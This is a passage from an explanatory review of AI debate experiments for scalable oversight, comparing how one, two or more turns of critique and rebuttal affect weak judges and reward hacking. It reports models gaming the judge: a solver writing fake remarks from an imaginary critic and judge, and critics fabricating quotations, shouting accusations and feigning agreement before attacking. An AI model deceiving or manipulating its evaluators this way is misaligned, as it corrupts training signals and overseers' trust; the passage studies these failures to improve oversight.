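Asking judges for an opinion after every round would show when they change their minds, but stating an opinion may make them more reluctant to change it. It would be safer to give separate groups the same debates cut off after two, four and six turns. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, so this experiment would mainly need new judges. The shortened debates might slightly understate what a two-turn debate can do, because the debaters knew they had three rounds and could save some arguments for later.

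## Short debates when the judge can see the whole problem

A debater can help a judge who has the whole problem by pointing out what to check. Suppose a model writes a program to find the largest number in a list, and the program wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. The judge can read every line but may not think of trying negative numbers. A critic who suggests trying −3 and −5 gives the judge an easy test without revealing any hidden evidence. By contrast, when a judge hasn't read the story under debate, a debater can help just by quoting it.

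When the judge can see the whole problem, experiments test whether argument can make up for the judge's lack of ability, as debate is supposed to do for people supervising more capable AI systems. They also test added turns more fairly, because an extra turn gives the judge no new evidence, such as a quotation or pixel, only more argument and the computation used to produce it. Experimenters could use the same computation for voting among several answers or for longer reasoning, so the best experiments compare debate with those methods.

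### One round or three

In six of the nine tasks that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024, the judge could see the whole problem. Five of these tasks were text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images. Each task had 128 questions, each with two possible answers. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro defended opposing answers over three rounds, arguing simultaneously in each round, for a total of six turns.

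Debate beat the weak baseline of consultancy on these tasks, but the comparison with the judge answering alone (depth 0) was much less favourable. On the text questions, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

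A p-value of 0.037 means that a difference at least this large would come up about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. With four judges and several kinds of task, one such result is weak evidence. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one, which removed both rounds of refutation, had no significant effect on judges' accuracy. Letting the debaters speak in sequence, so that the second could answer the first, made no significant difference either.

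Either the replies were poor or the judges couldn't use them. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody had trained these models to debate or judge, and that trained debaters might make better use of later rounds. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict didn't help, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored the debaters', which was better.

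The judge in these experiments also starts with two answers, one of which is right. This leaves less for a critic to do, since a critic's first job is often to suggest a better alternative.

### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Checking a claim that line 7 of a long proof divides by zero is easier than checking the whole proof, and checking a reply to that claim may be easier still. If this pattern continues, each added turn should make the judge's task simpler. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 university graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions.

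Some participants answered a question alone. Others first read two people's answers, with their reasoning. A third group also read two critiques of those answers, and on two of the sets a fourth group also read two critiques of the critiques. The last person in each chain acts as the judge, having seen 0, 2, 4 or 6 statements. The two people who write each pair of statements work independently, so each pair adds only one level of replies. Nobody has to defend a wrong answer, so this tests critique among honest people, without a debate's opposing incentives.

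The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Questions | Alone | After 2 statements | After 4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |

Reading two answers added 11.4 percentage points on average, and reading two critiques as well added another 4.6. People usually took no longer when they had more to read. On the Chinese passages, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

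But a judge who reads four statements is using the work of five people, and five people could also just vote. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of using the same amount of work:

| Questions | Five people answer and vote | Two answer; three critique and vote | Two answer; two critique; one judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| School mathematics | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
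| Chinese reading | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service examination | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

The deeper chain did at least as well as the votes every time, but its average lead over a vote among critics was only 1.6 points, or one question in 64. With seven people, the chain with six statements led the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, or two to three questions. These results fit the hypothesis, but a vote would also have produced most of the improvement in the first table.

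The judges did more than follow the majority of what they read. In mathematics, they scored 90.6% after four statements, while a rule that followed the majority would have scored 81.3%.

In a second experiment, people judged AI models' answers and critiques on harder questions, where the models did better than people working alone. "7B" and "72B" are the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

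| Questions and model | Person alone | After 2 statements | After 4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Reading two of the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 23 points on average. The next pair of statements raised it by 2.3 points, and the pair after that lowered it by 0.4. Most of the first gain came from the model being better at the questions than the people were. People who had read its answers were only 1.6 to 7 points more accurate than the answers themselves.

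Models judging their own answers gained less. Across all questions, their critiques seldom improved on their first answers. On questions they got right only some of the time, the first critique usually helped and later ones added little. For example, Gemma 2 9B rose from 19.7% to 24.4% on science questions after one level of critique, then fell to 22.6% and stayed there.

One reason is that these models were bad at settling disagreements. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when it saw one right answer and one wrong one, little better than picking between them at random, and 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A critic like this mostly repeats what the answers agree on, and critiquing its critiques doesn't add the ability to settle disagreements.

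### One critique, with and without rebuttals

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave judges a task closer to training. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution, and the critic may agree or disagree with it. The experiment has four formats:

- **Depth 1:** the judge sees only the solution.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer then defends the solution in two more speeches, for three turns in total.
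- **Depth 2:** the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening statement.
- **Full debate:** two simultaneous rounds follow the opening statement, for six turns in total.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Tests or hidden target grids showed which solutions were right. A June 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues added mathematics.

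Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for approving right solutions and one for rejecting wrong ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. For right solutions, precision is the share of approved solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because its F1 score for wrong solutions is zero.

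| Task | Debaters / judge | Depth 1 | Consultancy | Depth 2 | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
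| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On puzzles and programming, full debate beat consultancy in three of the five original pairings, by 14.0 points (hundredths of macro-F1) with the Gemini models, 15.7 with Claude Opus and 14.0 with the larger Qwen models. The other two pairings showed no significant difference. The size of the effect depends partly on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen judge scored higher after consultancy than it had with the original prompt, and its gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

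Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions, a mistake that does more harm in training than rejecting right ones. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Moving from depth 1 to depth 2 added 17.7, 14.0 and 18.5 points in the three successful pairings. The four further turns of a full debate changed the score by at most 1.3 points, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of solutions.

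The mathematics results favour debate less when it is compared with no argument than when it is compared with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues count the gpt-oss pairing as a success because full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but that judge did best at depth 1, with no argument. Consultancy lowered its score, and debate only brought it back to about where it started. With the smallest judge, full debate scored 5 points lower than either the solution alone or the solution with one critique.

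A commenter on the update objected that even a judge who is guessing gets a higher macro-F1 by giving balanced verdicts. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves at random half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves at random 90% of the time has about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so the measure could favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for only about one of the 14 points for the larger Qwen judge on programming. The objection bears more on the size of the gains than on whether they exist, because debate also raised ordinary accuracy by 10.8 points with Gemini, 10.9 with Claude Opus and 7.6 with the larger Qwen models.

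### When a critic is useful to the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

They measured the first by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's at depth 1. The critic scored higher in the three successful pairings, slightly lower with gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points higher with the smaller Qwen models. Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

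For the second condition, they recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, judges did so at least 78% of the time in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after a full debate.

Five pairings can't establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so these results don't show whether one of them alone would be enough. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, and the split may partly reflect other differences in ability between the models.

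It is also unclear how much the successful judges contributed. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict alone. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check for themselves. A judge is useful if it can resist a mistaken or dishonest critic, but no critic in these experiments was trying to mislead anyone. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version of debate isn't adversarial.

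A weak judge may do better if the models resolve their disagreement before reporting to it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative format in which two models work through a disagreement step by step. The cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. The cooperative format also offers less protection than debate if both models make the same mistake, since neither has an incentive to expose it.

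### Choosing the solutions that win

A judge that does well on ordinary solutions may still be open to reward hacking once training puts pressure on it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates this pressure without training a model. It compares depths 1, 2 and 3 on programming problems, mathematical proofs in the Lean language (which a program can check) and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

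For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was right.

In best-of-n selection, a program draws n solutions at random and keeps the one the judge rates highest. With ten draws from 50 solutions, allowing repeats, the winner is among the judge's top five about 65% of the time. Arcadia Alignment measured how often the winning solution was correct. If selection makes the judge more confident but the chosen solutions less accurate, it is favoring solutions that fool the judge.

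This happened on the programming problems at depth 1, but on the puzzles the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. On the programming problems and the proofs, adding a critique reduced the damage from fooling the judge. A rebuttal then raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs, even though the proposer won more often.

Selecting the most effective critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference. A critic that just followed its instructions was about as useful as one chosen for winning. Arcadia Alignment also gave the proposer extra thinking time, equal in length to the longest debate. Debate did better than this on the programming problems and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

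The gain from rebuttals differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, possibly because the rules differed. Their critic could agree with a solution, whereas the critic here tried to lower the judge's opinion of every solution. Correct solutions therefore faced false objections, and a rebuttal let the proposer answer them. This critic also could not reason privately before writing, so it often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw. The judge had to give its estimate without first working through the argument, so it may have relied more on the proposer to point out bad objections.

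A rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, and on the proofs this seems to have helped wrong solutions more than right ones. These explanations are tentative because the main experiment covered only 28 questions in total. Another 30 questions, chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right, showed similar trends.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

All these experiments fix the number of turns in advance. A judge who could stop after any round might save time on easy questions and hear more about hard ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), using 100 of the easier questions about the QuALITY stories and articles. Unlike the other judges in this section, theirs couldn't see the text. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge.

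After each round of two turns, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either voted or asked for another round, up to five rounds. It was instructed to use as few rounds as possible without losing much accuracy, but it nearly always used all five. Its probabilities stayed close together until it received a message that no rounds were left.

One debate was about an article on lavish spending at a magazine publisher. The judge kept asking for more evidence, and the debaters kept repeating the same quotation about expense-account lunches. The judge's probability for one answer was 50% after the first round, then 60%, 70%, 70% and 60%, so the last three rounds produced no net change.

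The experiment mainly tested the effect of adding randomness to the debate. When the debaters varied their wording at random and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's probabilities, the judge chose the right answer more often than in the standard debates (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence because the experiment tested three kinds of randomness. The result also doesn't show that the extra rounds helped.

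The 2018 proposal limits the number of turns before the judge decides, but a debate could end earlier if a debater resigned, as in the vacation example. A debater knows whether it has anything left to say, while the judge has to guess and, in this case, loses nothing by allowing another round. The rules here also forbade the debaters to concede, so neither could signal that it had run out of arguments. Even if they could have resigned, they would have needed a reason to, such as the points that Barnes and Christiano deduct for continuing a dispute.

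In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic can come close to resigning by agreeing with the solution in the second turn. A developer could end the debate there and use the remaining turns only when the critic disagrees. In their full debates, however, the speeches continued whether or not the critic agreed.

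## Training models with one, two or three turns

In Elasky and colleagues' study, rebuttals changed few individual verdicts. The study didn't cover training, where a mistake that hardly matters in a single test can spread through everything a model writes.

### How a rare mistake spreads

As an invented example, suppose 1% of a model's solutions contain the sentence "I have checked this result twice", and the judge is slightly too generous to those solutions. If each training update multiplies the odds of the model writing the sentence by 1.05, about 99% of its solutions will contain it after 200 updates.

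Suppose a critique stops the judge from being impressed by the sentence. Before training, the critique affects at most one verdict in 100, so a test of the judge would show almost no benefit, but during training it keeps the sentence rare. The same could be true of a rebuttal that stops the judge from falling for a trick in the critique.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit flaws in that source unless something in the training prevents it. Debate keeps the judge fixed but adds a critic that learns alongside the model it criticises.

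A judge's flaws may also be easier to learn than the task itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, it learned to convince the judge on new problems more readily than it learned to solve them. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge may work on nearly all questions, while a mathematical skill may help with only some. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments can't show this effect, because best-of-n chooses among solutions to one question at a time and carries nothing over to the next.

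### Three protocols and one fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The setup therefore resembles using an older model to supervise a newer one.

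The experiment compared three protocols. Protocol A consists of Alice's solution alone, AB adds Bob's critique, and ABA also adds Alice's rebuttal. In all three, the judge decides only whether Alice's final answer is correct. In ABA, her rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution.

They also trained the model on the true answers, with no judge, to get a rough ceiling for the other methods.

One model plays both Alice and Bob under different instructions, and each can reason privately before writing. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, generates several versions of it and plays out the rest of the debate from each. It then updates the model on that turn only. Alice's solutions get about half the training in two-turn debates (AB) but only about a third in three-turn debates (ABA), so longer debates leave less training for the solutions.

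Extra turns use computing power only during training, because developers keep only Alice's first turn afterwards. Kenton and colleagues also say that Bob is allowed to lie, because they care only about whether his critiques improve Alice's solutions. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth.

### Measuring whether the judge is still right

Alice's reward is a poor guide to whether training is working, because it rises both when her solutions improve and when she fools the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

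MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it approves and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. At first, the judge approves 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After Alice learns to sound more convincing, the judge approves all 70 right answers and 25 of the wrong ones.

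| | Answers approved | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| After | 95% | 75% | 0.35 |

Alice's reward has risen by 25 points although she solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy has fallen by only 5 points, but the MCC shows more clearly that the judge can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC over the course of training.

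### One turn against two

The table shows the highest accuracy that Alice's solutions reached on the test problems.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| AB | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critique added 2.1 percentage points, closing about 45% of the gap between A and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, when they all tend to fail on a very hard problem. The four AB runs also weren't exact repeats, because three had different limits on the length of Bob's critiques and the fourth gave him different instructions.

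After the peak in A, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. In AB, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer. This difference matters more to developers than the peak itself, because without an answer key they can't see when accuracy peaks and could easily train a model like the one in A for too long.

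The transcripts from A show what Alice had learned. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. Alice answered 128, because she assumed that letter 9 always came first in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary could have typed letter 9 before lunch, or could type some older letters before it arrives.

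Although Protocol A has no Bob, Alice's solution included remarks from an imaginary opponent: "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." She also wrote imaginary comments from the judge and predicted an "Easy win". The real judge repeated her reasoning and approved the answer. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained this kind of impersonation, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Over the same training run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

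Late in the AB training, Alice didn't impersonate anyone, though she still took unjustified shortcuts. In one debate, she based a minimum on a value that the numbers in the problem could never produce. Bob pointed this out in a short critique, and the judge checked the algebra and ruled against her. In another, Bob invented a contradiction in her correct solution, but the judge worked through the steps and rejected his objection.

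It's less clear whether Bob has to learn too. Kenton and colleagues think he does, because in preliminary runs with critics that didn't learn, the results were no better than in A. Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from choosing the most effective critiques over ordinary ones. Both findings could hold if a fixed critic works at first but Alice eventually learns to get past it, since that would take more training than best-of-n selection can imitate. Arcadia Alignment also suspects its questions may have been too easy for a better critic to help.

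### A third turn for a weaker judge

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA did no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues attributed this to the critique, which already kept the judge's performance stable.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could seldom solve a problem itself. The number of turns made a clear difference with this judge. ABA did best, AB second and A worst, both in how well the judge's MCC held up and in how accurate Alice's solutions were on the test problems.

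The weakened judge with ABA nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with AB. Its MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a poor judge also slows learning.

These results fit the idea that a judge needs a rebuttal when it can't assess the critique alone, but the evidence is thin. Kenton and colleagues give the number of runs for the main comparison of A, AB and training on true answers, but not for the weakened judge or ABA, and they report no peak accuracies for those two. If there was only one run of each, chance could have affected the order.

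The comparison also suggests that letting the judge think longer is an alternative to adding a third turn. The weakened judge is the standard judge with less room to think, so restoring that room would give about the same accuracy with two turns. A rebuttal should be most valuable when the judge already thinks as long as it can and still can't assess the critique.

### What the rebuttals looked like

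With the weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold or capital letters. When he found a real mistake, it was nearly always a copying error. In AB, he easily swayed the judge.

In ABA, Alice responded in the same style, with bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did in AB, though its responses remained short. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative sign that extra turns help, but admit that neither Bob's critiques nor Alice's rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

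One ABA transcript shows how hard it is to tell what a rebuttal contributes. The problem gives y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ and asks for the sum of x and y. Alice solved it correctly. Bob named no mistake and only asked the judge to look carefully at her calculus. Alice replied that he had misrepresented her argument, restated the calculation and called his critique "baseless". The judge approved her answer and noted that Bob had offered no valid challenge. The judge could have reached both conclusions without the rebuttal, because the critique contained nothing to rebut. A direct test would be to get the same judge's verdict on the same debate with and without the last turn.

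### Limits on the critic

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's whole solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make. In the early runs without word limits, Bob's long critiques won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues saw Alice's accuracy collapse.

Alice can learn only if her right answers earn more on average than her wrong ones. If the judge approves 80% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones, training favours right answers. If Bob wins every debate, right and wrong answers both earn nothing, so training favours neither.

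Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The instructions stated the limit, and the training program deducted more from the reward the further a critique went over it. The same rule applied to rebuttals, but not to Alice's solutions or either player's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

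Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits could still let subtle errors through. A critic can point out a wrong sign in 50 words, but may need several hundred to show why a plausible lemma fails in one unusual case.

Instructions did not work as a substitute for the limits. In most runs, Bob was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but he got a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer, whether or not it was right. By the end of training, he rarely conceded and behaved just as he did when instructed to attack.

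A separate experiment suggests that the judge is also part of the problem, because a critic given the true answer can still fail to convince it. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give him useful feedback, or too hard to change.

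The judge's task was also harder than necessary because it had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, rather than whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob exposes a flaw in her reasoning, her answer may still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Much of the theoretical case for debate depends on the judge not having to do this.

### Another critic that learned to fool the judge

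A second training experiment from 2026 had a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work with a similar design. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. The experimenters compared a solution alone (depth 1) with a debate that ended after Bob's critique (depth 2) and one that added a rebuttal from Alice and a closing statement from Bob (depth 4).

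With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate made Alice's solutions more accurate than training at depth 1 did, though less accurate than training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods ended with similar accuracy.

In the depth-4 debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic, Bob, had learned to exploit the judge by denouncing every solution in harsh, emotional language. Because he had the fourth and last turn, he also learned to say in his first statement that a solution appeared correct and then condemn it when Alice could no longer respond.

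Alice's accuracy can improve even under such a judge. Suppose it approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Nearly all her solutions are rejected, but a right answer still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed Bob to mislead their weakened judge. He fabricated errors throughout training and the judge believed him, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

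Several differences could explain why one critic got out of control and the other didn't:

- **Easier problems.** Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the experimenters had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (fewer than 600 words) to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win often only by attacking correct work.
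- **Longer critiques.** The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per statement, several times the limit for DeepMind's critic.
- **A weaker judge.** The critic exploited both judges in the Qwen experiment, but more slowly and less severely when the judge was the Qwen model.
- **The last word.** Bob spoke last in both kinds of Qwen debate. He also spoke last in DeepMind's AB protocol, where the judge's performance stayed stable, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation.

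The length of the critiques looks like the most important difference. With no length limit, DeepMind's critic also learned to fool the judge, even though the problems were harder and the judge was better. Easier problems probably made this worse in the Qwen experiment, but they can't explain DeepMind's unlimited runs. The two experiments therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

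The Qwen evidence is also limited, because it comes from a single random seed and the experimenters put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the depth-1 comparison. Repeating the Qwen training with critiques of at most 150 words would test whether length is the cause. Ending the debate with Alice's rebuttal, as in ABA, would separately show how much of the damage came from giving Bob the last word.
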